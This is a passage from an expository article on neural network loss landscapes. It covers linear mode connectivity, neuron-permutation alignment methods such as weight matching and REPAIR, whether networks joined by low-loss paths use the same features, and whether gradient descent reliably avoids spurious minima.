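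The midpoint of the line is the average of the two networks' weights. If the loss is low there, the averaged network can replace the other two, whereas an ensemble has to run both because it averages their outputs. A flat line is weak evidence that both networks lie in one basin, a region where the loss is roughly convex, because convexity depends on every line in the region. Many researchers still take it as a sign of a shared basin. A flat line also doesn't show that the two networks rely on the same features of the data.

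### Networks that share their early training

In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) trained a network for a while, made two copies, and finished training each copy with the data in a different random order. They counted the copies as linearly connected if the error on the line between them rose by less than 2 percentage points. The table shows how much training the copies had to share to be linearly connected.

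| Network | Data | Shared part of training |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | none |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 20% |

Except in LeNet, a small fully connected network, starting both copies from identical weights was not enough to keep the loss low on the line between them. Differences in data order early in training could still create a barrier of high loss. They no longer did so after the first few percent of training on CIFAR-10, or after 16% to 20% on ImageNet, possibly because each neuron's role is settled by then and stays the same in both copies.

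This also helps explain why averaging works well for fine-tuned networks. In 2022, Wortsman and colleagues averaged many fine-tuned copies of one pretrained network and set a new accuracy record on ImageNet.

### The permutation conjecture

Networks trained from different starting weights may not use the same neuron for the same role. In *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021) conjectured that, if the networks are wide enough, a suitable reordering of their neurons would remove the loss barrier on the straight line between most solutions that SGD finds.

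The weaker reading of the conjecture is that, for any two networks, we can reorder the neurons so that the loss stays low on the straight line between them. The stronger reading, the only one that describes a single basin, is that we can choose one order for each network that works for all pairs at once.

The first evidence was indirect. Entezari and colleagues measured barriers between independently trained networks and barriers between randomly reordered copies of one network, and found no statistically significant difference. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, object that the same result would appear if no reordering could connect independently trained networks. Entezari and colleagues also searched for good reorderings directly, but the search took days and lowered the barriers only modestly.

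### Matching neurons by their weights

Ainsworth and colleagues found a faster search method, called weight matching, which reorders the neurons of network B to bring its weights as close as possible to those of network A. Reordering doesn't change the lengths of the weight vectors, so minimizing the squared distance is the same as maximizing the sum of the dot products between paired vectors.

Suppose two students of the earlier teacher, with vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), have nearly finished training. A has the neurons (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 1), and B has (0, 0.9) and (1, 0.1). The products are:

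| | B's first neuron | B's second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| A's first neuron | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| A's second neuron | 0.90 | 0.20 |

Keeping B's order gives a sum of 0.09 + 0.20 = 0.29, and swapping its neurons gives 0.91 + 0.90 = 1.81, so the method swaps them. By the loss formula given earlier, A has a loss of 0.0063 and B a loss of 0.0023. Averaging A and B without the swap gives a loss of 0.089, because both averaged neurons lie near the diagonal. Averaging them after the swap gives the neurons (0.95, 0.1) and (0.05, 0.95) and a loss of 0.0035.

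Choosing one entry from each row and column of a matrix to maximize the sum is called an assignment problem. A layer of 512 neurons can be ordered in about 10¹¹⁶⁶ ways, but standard algorithms find the best order in a number of steps that grows as the cube of the layer's size.

With two or more hidden layers, the problem is much harder because reordering a layer changes both its incoming and outgoing weights, so the best order for one layer depends on the order of its neighbours. Ainsworth and colleagues proved that finding the best combination is NP-hard. Their algorithm therefore keeps the order of all layers but one fixed, solves the assignment problem for that layer, and moves on to another, until no change helps. It eventually stops because each change increases the total sum and there are only finitely many orders. For three hidden layers of 512 neurons, the algorithm took three seconds.

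A small example shows why the outgoing weights matter. Two networks each output their input x, exactly or nearly. Both have two units per hidden layer and the same weights into the first layer. In one network, the first unit passes x on and the second contributes nothing, while in the other the roles are reversed. Matching by incoming weights alone does not reorder the units, and the averaged network outputs about x/2. If the matching also uses the outgoing weights, it swaps the units, and the averaged network outputs about x.

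### How much width it takes

In the 2022 experiments, weight matching completely removed the barrier for fully connected networks on MNIST. It also gave the first barrier-free line between two independently trained ResNets on CIFAR-10, but only at 32 times the usual width, which makes most weight matrices about a thousand times larger. At normal width, neither ResNet-20 nor VGG-16 showed linear connectivity.

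For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, matching lowered the barrier by 67%. The averaged network classified 51% of images correctly, while a ResNet-50 normally reaches about 76%. When the algorithm went through the layers only once, instead of repeating until nothing changed, accuracy was about 7%.

Two other methods gave similar results. One pairs neurons whose outputs agree on the training data, and the other searches directly for the reordering that minimizes the loss of the averaged network. The direct search worked best but took far more computation. Ainsworth and colleagues list further failures, including with networks early in training, VGG networks on MNIST, and networks trained with badly chosen learning rates.

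These failures don't refute the conjecture, because a better reordering may exist that no method has found. A network of realistic width has so many possible orders that the conjecture is practically impossible to disprove.

Even when the loss stays flat along the line between networks, averaging them doesn't always improve accuracy. The average of five matched MNIST networks had a test loss of 0.073, compared with 0.111 to 0.153 for the originals, but its accuracy was 98.3%, slightly below their 98.5% to 98.7%.

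### Two perfect networks that no reordering connects

Ainsworth and colleagues also constructed two networks for which reordering can't work. The inputs are points (x₁, x₂) in a square, and the task is to pick out those with x₁ < 0 and x₂ > 0. Each network has two hidden layers of two neurons and solves the task perfectly. Network A checks x₂ in the first hidden layer and x₁ in the second, and network B checks them in the opposite order.

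Reordering moves neurons only within a layer, so it can't align the two tests. The neurons in each of B's two hidden layers can be ordered in two ways, which gives four combinations, and the line from A to B has a barrier in all four.

So not all good solutions are linearly connected after reordering. The conjecture can still hold for the solutions that SGD finds, but the example shows how it could fail in practice, since two training runs might put the same feature in different layers.

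### Averaging shrinks the activations

Part of the remaining barrier has a simple cause. Suppose two matched neurons have outputs with the same variance σ² and a correlation of ρ across inputs. The average of the two outputs has variance

½(1 + ρ)σ²

Matched neurons are never perfectly correlated, so their average varies less than either original. If their correlation ρ is 0.4, the variance falls to 70%. Ten layers that each shrank the variance this much would reduce the signal's standard deviation to 17% of normal, and the network's output would hardly depend on its input.

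Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues (2022) called this variance collapse and proposed a correction in *REPAIR*:

1. Reorder B's neurons to match A's, and average the weights.
2. Run some training data through A, B and the averaged network, and record the mean and standard deviation of every neuron's value before the activation function.
3. Shift and rescale each neuron of the averaged network so that its mean and standard deviation equal the averages of those in A and B.

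The shifts and scales can become part of the weights and biases, so the corrected network is no larger. Jordan and colleagues reported that the correction reduced barriers by 60% to 100% across many architectures, including by 74% for ResNet-50 on ImageNet and 90% for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

However, the corrected networks no longer lie on the original straight line. REPAIR therefore shows that averaging can preserve what the networks learned, but it is weaker evidence about the loss surface between them. Networks with batch normalization need a similar correction, because batch normalization rescales neurons using stored statistics that are wrong for an averaged network. Ainsworth and colleagues recomputed these statistics in their ImageNet experiment. Their ResNet-20 networks instead used layer normalization, which rescales the activations separately for each input and so counteracts the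 shrinking without an extra step.

### Better than either end

In *BUMP*, Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) looked for the best point on the line instead of the worst. They trained 100 ResNet-20 networks at 16 times the usual width on CIFAR-10 and matched them in 50 pairs. Moving a tenth of the way from one network toward its matched partner raised test accuracy by 0.18 percentage points on average, but accuracy then fell toward the midpoint.

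The name stands for "brief unexpected mid-interpolation peak", although the peaks are near the ends. The gain is tiny but consistent, and it depends on the direction. Without matching, the same step lowered accuracy by 0.07 points, and a step toward a random point at the same distance barely changed it. The gains were smaller at 4 and 8 times the usual width, and negligible at normal width. When Kiss and colleagues removed 95% of the weights, accuracy fell from about 94.5% to 74.6%, and the gain grew to about 1.5 points.

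### Why width helps

Ferbach, Goujaud and colleagues (2024) proved a version of the conjecture in *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport*. For networks with one hidden layer, the argument is roughly as follows:

1. As in Shevchenko and Mondelli's argument about curved paths, the trained neurons of a wide network resemble independent draws from one distribution.
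2. Two training runs therefore give two samples from the same distribution.
3. Optimal transport is the problem of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest total cost. For two samples of n neurons each, the cheapest plan pairs them one to one, so it is a reordering.
4. As n grows, the samples fill the same region more densely and the paired neurons get closer together. Every network on the line is then nearly the same as the two at its ends.

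If the neurons occupy a region of dimension m, with m greater than two, the typical distance between paired neurons shrinks roughly as n^(−1/m), where n is the number of neurons. Halving the distance takes about 1,000 times as many neurons when m is 10, and about a million times as many when m is 20. Networks whose weight vectors stay in few dimensions should therefore be easier to connect, and the experiments of Ferbach and colleagues were consistent with this.

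They also derived upper and lower bounds on the width that deep networks need. These results assume that the neurons within each layer have independent weights, which is true of random starting weights, but training can break this independence. The theory thus supports the conjecture well for wide networks with one hidden layer but explains only part of what happens in deep ones.

### Transformers need rotations

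Reordering neurons is not enough for transformers, which have more symmetries. Each layer takes its input from a shared vector, the residual stream, and adds its output to it. Before using the vector, a layer normalizes it. One common method, RMSNorm, divides the vector by its root-mean-square size, which doesn't change when the vector rotates. We can therefore rotate the whole residual stream and undo the rotation in the weight matrices that use it, without changing the function the transformer computes. The other common method, LayerNorm, is equivalent to RMSNorm after some changes to the neighbouring weights.

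In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) used this symmetry along with the reordering of neurons and attention heads. They found the transformations in several ways, including weight matching, which uses only the weights, and learned matching, which starts from the weight-matching result and adjusts the transformations by gradient descent to lower the loss near the middle of the line. The transformations change network B's weights without changing the function it computes.

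They tested small vision transformers (ViTs) and one pair of small GPT-2-style language models, all with six layers. These are the loss barriers on test data:

| Alignment | ViT, CIFAR-10 | ViT, CIFAR-100 | GPT-2, BookCorpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned, reordering only | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
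| Learned, with rotations | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

For the vision transformers, the barrier disappears without any widening. For the language models, the barrier of 0.41 is low compared with 4.35 but not negligible, because it multiplies the perplexity by about 1.5. It falls within the range of 0.18 to 0.45 that Zhang and colleagues measured between their aligned language models.

Learned matching hardly changed the reorderings that weight matching had found. Most of the improvement came from small corrections to the rotation, so a better way to compute rotations from the weights might achieve much of the same improvement without training data.

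### Layers made of experts

Many large language models replace some layers of a transformer with a mixture of experts, a set of small networks with a gate that sets how much each one contributes to the output for a given input. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures*, proved that the gate has only two symmetries, apart from special cases. The output stays the same if we reorder the experts together with their gate weights, or if we add the same amount to every expert's score. The second change has no effect on the barrier, so only the order of the experts matters.

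The method first matches the experts and then the neurons inside each pair of matched experts. With four experts there are 24 possible orders, few enough to try them all. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the method usually picked one of the five best. The barrier for the order it picked was higher than the best order's barrier by at most about 3% of the gap between the best order's barrier and the barrier without alignment.

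The networks in these tests were much more alike than independently trained ones. Tran and colleagues inserted expert layers with random weights into a transformer and trained only those layers, with different random seeds. In the main experiments, they replaced only one layer, so the rest of the two networks was identical. The low barriers show that matching the experts works, but not that the loss stays low on a straight line between two separately trained mixture-of-experts models.

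### A flat line without any reordering

The usual explanation for why width helps is that wider networks have more possible neuron orders, so a good one is more likely to exist. In *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025) found that very wide networks may not need reordering. They widened fully connected networks and VGG-11 by a factor of 16 and ResNet-20 by a factor of 32, then averaged pairs of independently trained networks. The table shows how many percentage points of test accuracy the averages lost.

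| Network and data | No reordering | After weight matching |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Fully connected, Fashion-MNIST | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 1.3 | 7.0 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 2.7 | 5.1 |

Each value is an average over only three pairs, and the results after matching varied a lot. The drop for matched ResNets also contrasts with *Git Re-Basin*, which found a line with no barrier. Training may explain the difference, since Ito and colleagues used six times the weight decay.

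Their explanation is that the averaged network runs both originals side by side. Consider two networks without biases:

1. Before the ReLU, the first layer of the average computes half of A's values plus half of B's. If few neurons matter in each network, and mostly different ones, the ReLU acts on the two halves almost separately.
2. The next layer's weights are also half of A's plus half of B's. Multiplying them by the features gives a quarter of what A would compute, a quarter of what B would compute, and two cross terms, in which one network's weights act on the other's features.
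3. If each network's weights give almost zero on the other's features, the cross terms vanish. Ito and colleagues call this reciprocal orthogonality.
4. The same thing happens in every layer, so after ℓ layers each network contributes (½)^ℓ of its normal output.

The average then gives the same answers as an ensemble of the two networks, but its outputs are too small. After ten layers, they are scaled by a factor of less than a thousandth, unless normalization layers compensate. As on the earlier path through the origin, tiny outputs give a high loss even when the largest output is for the correct class. Ito and colleagues therefore multiplied the outputs by a constant fitted on a fifth of the test set. On the rest, the loss barriers were then between 0.01 and 0.09.

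Without this correction, the loss on the line can remain well above that of the original networks, so there can still be a barrier in the usual sense. The result also depends on strong weight decay, which makes each network use few directions in weight space. With weight decay 30 times weaker, large barriers returned for VGG-11 and ResNet-20.

Low loss along the straight line between two networks does not necessarily mean that they share one solution. Averaging works after weight matching because paired neurons do similar things, but it works in these very wide networks because the two networks hardly interfere with each other.

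The two ideas can be combined. Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai (2026), in *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*, reorder neurons to make the cross terms small rather than the weights similar. They report that this reduces the width needed for the loss to stay flat along the line once the outputs are corrected. It also let them merge networks trained on different data, such as MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, by adding the weights instead of averaging them. Weight matching works poorly on such pairs, presumably because their neurons have less in common.

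### Fixing the order in advance

If neuron order is the obstacle, an architecture that fixes the order should make reordering unnecessary. One way to fix it is to set some weights to random constants that differ between neurons but stay the same in every training run. Swapping two neurons then changes the network's function, so the network no longer has exact permutation symmetry.

Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues showed in *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) that this isn't always enough. When the fixed weights were all zero, which in effect removes a different set of connections from each neuron, the barrier between separately trained networks stayed high, and reordering still lowered it about as much as in standard networks. When the fixed weights were large, the loss was flat along the line between fully connected networks without reordering, and closer to flat for ResNets.

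This happens because neighbouring pixels in the data are strongly correlated, so a neuron with no connection to one pixel can get nearly the same information from the others. Two neurons with different missing connections can therefore still exchange roles with only a small increase in weight size, and different training runs can assign the roles differently. The missing connections break the exact symmetry, but an approximate symmetry remains on the inputs that the network receives.

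Data that vary in few directions should make such exchanges easier. Bürgin and colleagues tested this with synthetic data and large fixed weights. When the data varied in 2 dimensions, the average of two networks was 46 percentage points less accurate on the training data than the originals. The gap was 16 points with 8 dimensions and 6 points with 32.

These results support the idea that much of the barrier arises because matching neurons play different roles in the two networks. But large fixed weights also make the networks more alike in general, because training changes a smaller part of each neuron. This alone would flatten the loss along the line, and Bürgin and colleagues proved that it also limits what the network can learn.

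### Which forms of the conjecture survive

The network pair with its two tests in opposite layers disproves the claim that reordering connects all good solutions. The evidence is also mostly against this claim when it is limited to solutions that SGD finds at ordinary widths. Sonthalia and colleagues still measured a barrier of 5.9 between ResNet-18 networks on ImageNet after reordering. Better search methods could lower such barriers, but nothing so far suggests that reordering alone would bring them to zero.

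The weaker reading of the conjecture, which concerns one pair of networks at a time, is well supported for very wide networks on small image datasets, and there is a proof for networks with one hidden layer. For transformers, a broader version that allows rotations looks promising. The evidence so far comes from small vision models and a few small language models, and a loss barrier remains between the language models.

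The stronger reading, that there is a single basin, has less support. Matching network A to B, B to C and C back to A doesn't necessarily return the neurons to their original order, so pairwise matches may be inconsistent. Crisostomi's method avoids this by aligning a whole collection of networks to one shared order. The low loss of the five averaged MNIST networks is evidence that a shared order can work, at least on an easy task.

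But in the earlier three-neuron example, no reordering of the neurons kept the loss flat on the straight line between two of the perfect solutions. The star-shaped region that Sonthalia and colleagues conjectured fits that example better than a single basin does.

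## Do networks joined by a low-loss path behave alike?

Networks joined by a low-loss path do not necessarily behave alike. Every network on the path fits the data used to measure the loss, but these networks can make different mistakes and rely on different features of the input. A straight low-loss path is better evidence of similar behaviour than a curved one, mainly when the two networks share part of their training.

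Even a straight low-loss path can join networks that use different features. Suppose that each training image has a shape feature x₁, a background feature x₂ and a target y, and that all three are always equal, either to 1 or to −1. The linear model ux₁ + wx₂ then has zero loss whenever u + w = 1. The solution (u, w) = (1, 0) uses only the shape and (0, 1) uses only the background, yet the loss is zero all along the straight line between them. On new images with random backgrounds, the average loss along this line is w², which is 0 for the shape solution and 1 for the background solution.

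### Different mistakes at the same loss

In 2018, Draxler and colleagues compared the test images that separately trained networks misclassified. For ResNets and DenseNets, the overlap was at most 70%, even though low-loss paths joined the networks.

Garipov and colleagues showed that the function the network computes also changes along the path. They averaged the outputs of a trained ResNet-164 and a second network from the low-loss curve. The ensemble can be more accurate than both members only if they make different mistakes. On CIFAR-100, its error began to fall when the second network was at about t = 0.1. From t = 0.4 onward, the ensemble was as accurate as one made of the two endpoints. The curve therefore doesn't just follow a symmetry such as rescaling, because averaging the outputs of identical functions wouldn't reduce the error.

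Such changes may not show up in the loss, because it reduces all the outputs to one number. Lanzillotta and Hofmann (2026) work this out for squared loss in *Flat oceans*. If a network fits every target exactly, changing its outputs by a root-mean-square amount δ raises the loss by ½δ², so a change of 0.1 adds only 0.005. If the fit isn't exact, the outputs can change without affecting the loss. For example, errors of 0.1 and 0 on two examples give the same loss as errors of 0 and 0.1.

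Networks can also make different mistakes when the loss is flat along the straight lines between them. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) describes experiments from 2022 that extended the method of Frankle and colleagues from two copies of a partly trained network to many. If the copies had shared enough training, random weighted averages of their weights almost always had a lower training loss than the copies did. But when the copies didn't fit the data perfectly, the fraction of training examples that all of them classified correctly was well below their average accuracy.

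Part of that gap follows from arithmetic. If ten networks each misclassify a different 2% of the examples, all ten are right on only 80%. The copies clearly make different mistakes, but they could still rely on the same features.

### Planting a shortcut

*Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2023) defines a network's mechanism by the input changes to which the network is invariant. The paper treats an input as produced by independent factors, such as shape and background, and changes one factor at random while keeping the others fixed. If the average loss stays the same, the network is invariant to that change. Two networks are mechanistically similar if they are invariant to the same set of changes. In the linear example, (1, 0) is invariant to the background and (0, 1) to the shape, so they are dissimilar. Whether two networks count as similar depends on which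 changes the researcher considers.

It is hard to change a single factor in a real photograph, so Lubana and colleagues planted artificial cues in existing datasets:

- In CIFAR-10, they added a box of 3 × 3 pixels whose position depends on the class.
- In CIFAR-100, the colour of the box gives the first digit of the class number and its position gives the second.
- In a dataset called Dominoes, they joined each CIFAR-10 image to a picture of clothing from the matching class of Fashion-MNIST.

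The researchers could then remove the cue, randomize it, or keep it and replace the original image. Networks learn such simple cues more readily than they learn to recognize objects. When every training image had a cue, the networks ignored the rest of the image.

Lubana and colleagues trained VGG-13 and ResNet-18 networks on data with and without cues, then looked for paths between the two kinds of network. They found low loss along a quadratic curve of the type Garipov and colleagues used, but the straight line had a loss barrier, even after they reordered the neurons. Networks at different points on the curve responded differently when the cue was randomized, so the mechanism changed along the curve.

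Such curves are unsurprising in theory, because Nguyen's theorem shows that in very wide networks all low-loss solutions are connected, whatever features they use. Lubana and colleagues also cite a theorem by Şimşek and colleagues, but it is less relevant here because it covers only paths between solutions that compute the same function.

### Does a barrier imply a different mechanism?

Lubana and colleagues conjecture that two trained networks must use different mechanisms if a loss barrier remains on the straight line between them after accounting for the reordering of neurons and other symmetries.

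Their proof for a simple case establishes something else: networks that rely on features of different complexity can't have a flat line between them. It concerns ReLU networks with one hidden layer, equal positive output weights and zero loss, and goes roughly like this:

1. If the loss is zero along the whole line, the output on each training example is constant along it.
2. Each neuron's output on an example is a convex function of the position on the line. A sum of convex functions can be constant only if each of them is linear, so no neuron can switch on or off along the way.
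3. Paired neurons must therefore be active on the same examples.
4. Features of different complexity require neurons that are active on different shares of the examples, so no reordering can match them.

In this setting, if the loss stays flat along the straight line between two networks, their mechanisms can't differ in one particular way. But the proof doesn't establish the conjecture that networks with a barrier between them must have different mechanisms.

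Some hand-built networks contradict the conjecture if it is taken to cover all solutions. In the pair described earlier that tests two coordinates in opposite layers, both networks depend on both coordinates and so have the same invariances, yet no reordering removes the barrier. The three-neuron solutions (½v₁, ½v₁, v₂) and (v₁, ½v₂, ½v₂) are another example, and they even compute the same function. These examples don't show that the conjecture fails for solutions that SGD finds, which are Lubana and colleagues' main concern.

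The conjecture is hard to test on separately trained networks. As *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) points out, a barrier that remains after reordering may mean that the networks learned different functions, or only that the search missed a better order. Ordinary ResNet-20 networks still have barriers between them after reordering, but this alone isn't enough to conclude that they rely on different features.

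Fine-tuning largely avoids this problem because the new network starts with the old one's neurons. Lubana and colleagues trained networks on images with cues, then fine-tuned them on images without cues. When they used a small learning rate, the loss stayed flat along the line between the original and fine-tuned networks, and the fine-tuned network still relied on the cue. A large learning rate produced a loss barrier along that line and made the network invariant to the cue.

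They also created barriers on purpose by adding two terms to the fine-tuning loss. The first term pushes the loss on images with cues up to about 1 at random points on the line back to the original network. The second makes the network's internal representations of images with and without cues more similar within each class. The table shows test accuracy for ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with cues in 60% of the images, then fine-tuned on 2,500 images without cues.

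| Fine-tuning | No cue | Correct cue | Random cue | Correct cue, random image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, small learning rate | 75.8% | 98.7% | 17.5% | 90.1% |
| Ordinary, medium learning rate | 75.7% | 98.4% | 23.6% | 83.4% |
| With both added terms | 74.1% | 71.5% | 73.4% | 8.8% |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the networks performed well on clean images but still relied on the cue whenever it was present. With the added terms, the cue made almost no difference, and accuracy fell to chance when only the cue was informative. Without the barrier term, accuracy in the last column was 24.4%, so that term contributed to the change.

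A barrier doesn't determine what the network learns instead. With the barrier term alone, accuracy on Dominoes was 74.2% without the clothing picture and 40.4% with the correct one. Lubana and colleagues suggest that such networks learn to avoid the class the cue indicates. But accuracy was about as low with random clothing pictures (41.8%), so it seems more likely that any clothing picture disturbed the network.

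### Text classifiers in separate groups

In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) found a similar pattern without planting any cues. They studied 100 copies of BERT, a pretrained language model, fine-tuned on MNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the order of the training data and the random starting weights of the final layer.

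For each pair of networks, Juneja and colleagues measured the convexity gap, the highest barrier on any part of the straight line between them. They then grouped together networks with small gaps between them. On MNLI, this gave a main group and a smaller group of 12. They repeated the analysis for QQP (judging whether two questions mean the same thing) and CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical).

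They compared the groups on ordinary validation data and on diagnostic data that differ from the training data in a chosen way. In each diagnostic pair for MNLI, the two sentences share their words but the second doesn't follow from the first, as with "The dog scared the cat" and "The dog was scared by the cat".

| Task and score | Ordinary data, main group | Ordinary data, smaller group | Diagnostic data, main group | Diagnostic data, smaller group |
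|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, accuracy | 84.4% | 83.9% | 30.1% | 9.6% |
| QQP, F1 score | 0.879 | 0.872 | 0.436 | 0.424 |
| CoLA, correlation with labels | 0.601 | 0.600 | 0.537 | 0.576 |

The difference is clearest for MNLI, where networks in the smaller group mostly treat sentences as unordered sets of words, while those in the main group rely more on grammar. But the main group's score of 30.1% is still below the 50% expected from guessing, and it tends to do worse than the smaller group on another diagnostic set, where the second sentence is a grammatical part of the first but doesn't follow from it.

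The evidence from the other tasks is weaker. On CoLA, the smaller "group" is a single network out of 48. On QQP, the groups differ by 7 standard deviations on ordinary data but only 2.4 on diagnostic data, so the barrier may reflect overall quality more than a particular strategy. Copies of RoBERTa, a model with the same architecture as BERT but longer pretraining, had barriers of similar size on MNLI but no clear groups, so a barrier between fine-tuned copies doesn't always mark a different strategy.

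The groups probably don't differ only in the order of their neurons. When Juneja and colleagues matched neurons within each attention head, the existing order was already the best they could find. More fine-tuning on QQP didn't merge the groups. Some networks near the border moved toward the main group, but those near the centre of either group moved closer to it.

Curved paths between the two MNLI groups were easy to find. Along them, the loss on ordinary data stayed nearly constant, but the loss on the diagnostic pairs peaked. Along the straight line between the groups, the loss peaked on ordinary data but not on the diagnostic pairs. A path with nearly constant loss on ordinary data can therefore pass through networks that generalize badly.

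### Shared training and shared features

Lanzillotta and Hofmann recently compared loss and function in preliminary experiments with small networks on MNIST. They again used copies that shared their early training. For networks along the straight line between two copies, they measured the loss and how far the outputs were from those of the copies.

As in earlier experiments, the loss stayed much lower along paths between most copies than along paths between independently trained networks. Outputs along the paths between copies also stayed closer to those of the two endpoints, especially when the copies had shared more training. On test images, however, the outputs could vary noticeably even where the loss and error were stable.

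Along the lines between copies, most neurons also stayed on or off for the same images, which happened much less often between independent networks. This resembles the condition in the proof by Lubana and colleagues, though it doesn't explain how shared training produces the agreement.

Yunis found that networks joined by a flat line shared a few top singular vectors, the directions that a weight matrix amplifies most. Networks without shared early training had neither the flat line nor the shared directions.

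If these directions carry the main features, networks made to avoid them should learn different features. Yunis tested this on images that pair an MNIST digit with a CIFAR picture, where ordinarily trained networks use only the digit. The method trains networks in successive rounds and uses singular vectors to restrict the gradient. In later rounds, the networks relied heavily on the CIFAR half.

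In a harder test on data unlike the training data, however, ensembles built this way did no better than ensembles of ordinary networks. Their members' internal representations were about as similar to one another as those from ordinary repeated runs. Yunis suggests that the new networks may have been the old ones with their neurons reordered. Avoiding a direction in weight space doesn't guarantee a new feature, because the same feature can reappear in other neurons.

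### New inputs

How flat a region remains on new inputs depends on the data used to find it. Lanzillotta and Hofmann constructed weight changes that barely altered a network's outputs on 1,000 training images but immediately altered its outputs on other images.

Larger datasets gave more reliable results. In a fully trained network, changing the weights of a single layer in certain directions had no first-order effect on the outputs for 10,000 images. Adding 10,000 test images ruled out at most 5.6% of these directions in the second hidden layer and 2.9% in the third. So a region found to be flat with enough data can also be largely flat on new images of the same kind.

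This doesn't help with a shortcut that works on both the training and the test data. In the linear example, adding any number of images with matching backgrounds leaves the whole line at zero loss. Only images with mismatched backgrounds show which solutions depend on the background. A barrier between fine-tuned copies of one network is a good reason to test for this, but the test can still be needed when a low-loss path joins two networks.

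## Does gradient descent find good solutions reliably?

In practice, gradient descent is mostly reliable at finding good solutions. When large networks train with stable settings, repeated runs end at nearly the same loss, and most failures that developers report are sudden instabilities rather than slow convergence to a bad minimum. But no theorem guarantees this reliability for networks of practical size, and low-loss paths between trained networks are weaker evidence for it than they may seem.

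"Reliable" could mean that the landscape has no spurious minima (traps, for short), that training rarely ends in one, or that the traps it does end in are almost as good as the global minimum. Different results bear on each claim:

| Kind of result | Do traps exist? | Does training end in them? | How bad are they? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified spurious minimum | Yes, for that network | No information | Gives the loss of one trap |
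| Proof that all sublevel sets are connected | No strict ones, but perhaps flat ones | No information | No information |
| Low-loss path between two trained networks | No information | No information | No information |
| Convergence proof | Perhaps | No, if its conditions hold | No information |
| Repeated runs, best loss known | Yes, if checks confirm a stuck run | Gives a rate | Gives typical losses |
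| Repeated runs, best loss unknown | No information | Shows only whether runs end alike | No information |

### What connected sublevel sets rule out

If every sublevel set is connected, the landscape has no spurious minima that are strict, meaning that every nearby point has a higher loss. Suppose there were one at a point p with a loss of 0.3. Every point on a small enough sphere around p would have a loss above 0.3. Any path from p to a global minimum has to cross this sphere, so the loss along it rises above 0.3. But p and the global minimum both belong to the sublevel set at 0.3, so that set would be disconnected.

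The argument doesn't exclude flat traps, such as the earlier network whose neurons are all active on three data points.

The absence of spurious local minima doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will reach a global minimum. Sun and colleagues give the example of a three-weight linear network whose loss, in the notation used here, is ½(abc − 1)². Along the path (−1/t, √t, 1/t), the loss decreases only toward ½ as t grows, while b goes to infinity. Gradient descent with small steps wouldn't follow this path, because it keeps a² − b² nearly constant, but a general convergence proof still has to rule out paths like it. The proof also has to deal with saddle points, and finding a way down from one is NP-hard in general when only fourth or higher derivatives reveal it.

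### Paths between networks that trained well

Mode connectivity concerns only the lowest sublevel set or, for real trained networks, one close to it. A surface can have a connected floor and a separate trap higher up. One example is

L(x, y) = x²(3x² − 20x + 36 + y²)/100

The loss is zero on the line x = 0 and positive elsewhere, so a straight path of zero loss joins any two global minima. But the loss also has a strict spurious minimum at (3, 0), where its value is 0.27. Every path from there to the line x = 0 must reach a loss of at least 0.32, the value at (2, 0). The sublevel set at 0.3 therefore has two disconnected pieces.

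With small steps, every run that starts with x below 2 ends on the floor, while a run from (4, 0) ends in the trap. If the starting points are spread evenly over a thin strip along the x-axis from x = −4 to x = 4, about a quarter of the runs end in the trap. A researcher who kept only the successful runs would find zero-loss paths between all of them and would not detect the trap.

Mode connectivity experiments have the same selection effect, because they start from networks that have already trained well. They therefore can't show how often training fails. The outcomes of the original training runs are better evidence of that than the paths between the trained networks. A more direct test for traps would start from a run that ended at a high loss and look for a path to low loss along which the loss never rises.

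Gradient descent doesn't follow the low-loss paths between trained networks. A path search is given both endpoints and can adjust everything between them, whereas a training run starts from a random point with high loss and uses only the local slope. In the Gaussian ReLU problem with one extra neuron, for example, many runs fail to reach a perfect solution even though all perfect solutions are connected.

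### When a proof guarantees success

Sun and colleagues distinguish two ways to prove that training succeeds: showing that it can escape from bad regions, and showing that most starting points never lead into them. They consider the second more promising for neural networks because it can work even if the landscape has traps.

*Gradient Descent Learns One-hidden-layer CNN* (Du, Lee and colleagues, 2017) gives a proof of this kind for a small convolutional network. The network cuts the input into k non-overlapping patches and applies the same filter, a weight vector w, to each. It then applies a ReLU and sums the results, weighted by a = (a₁, …, aₖ). A teacher network of the same form, with filter w\* and output weights a\*, generates the targets. The inputs are Gaussian, and gradient descent trains both the student's w and a on the population loss.

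In this problem, gradient descent turns the filter w toward w\* when a·a\* is positive and away from w\* when it is negative. At the spurious minimum, the filter points directly opposite w\*, and the output weights fit the targets as well as that filter allows.

Du and colleagues proved that gradient descent with small enough steps finds the teacher if the starting weights meet three conditions:

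- a·a\* is positive.
- The angle between w and w\* is less than 90 degrees.
- The sum of the student's output weights is no larger in absolute value than the sum of the teacher's.

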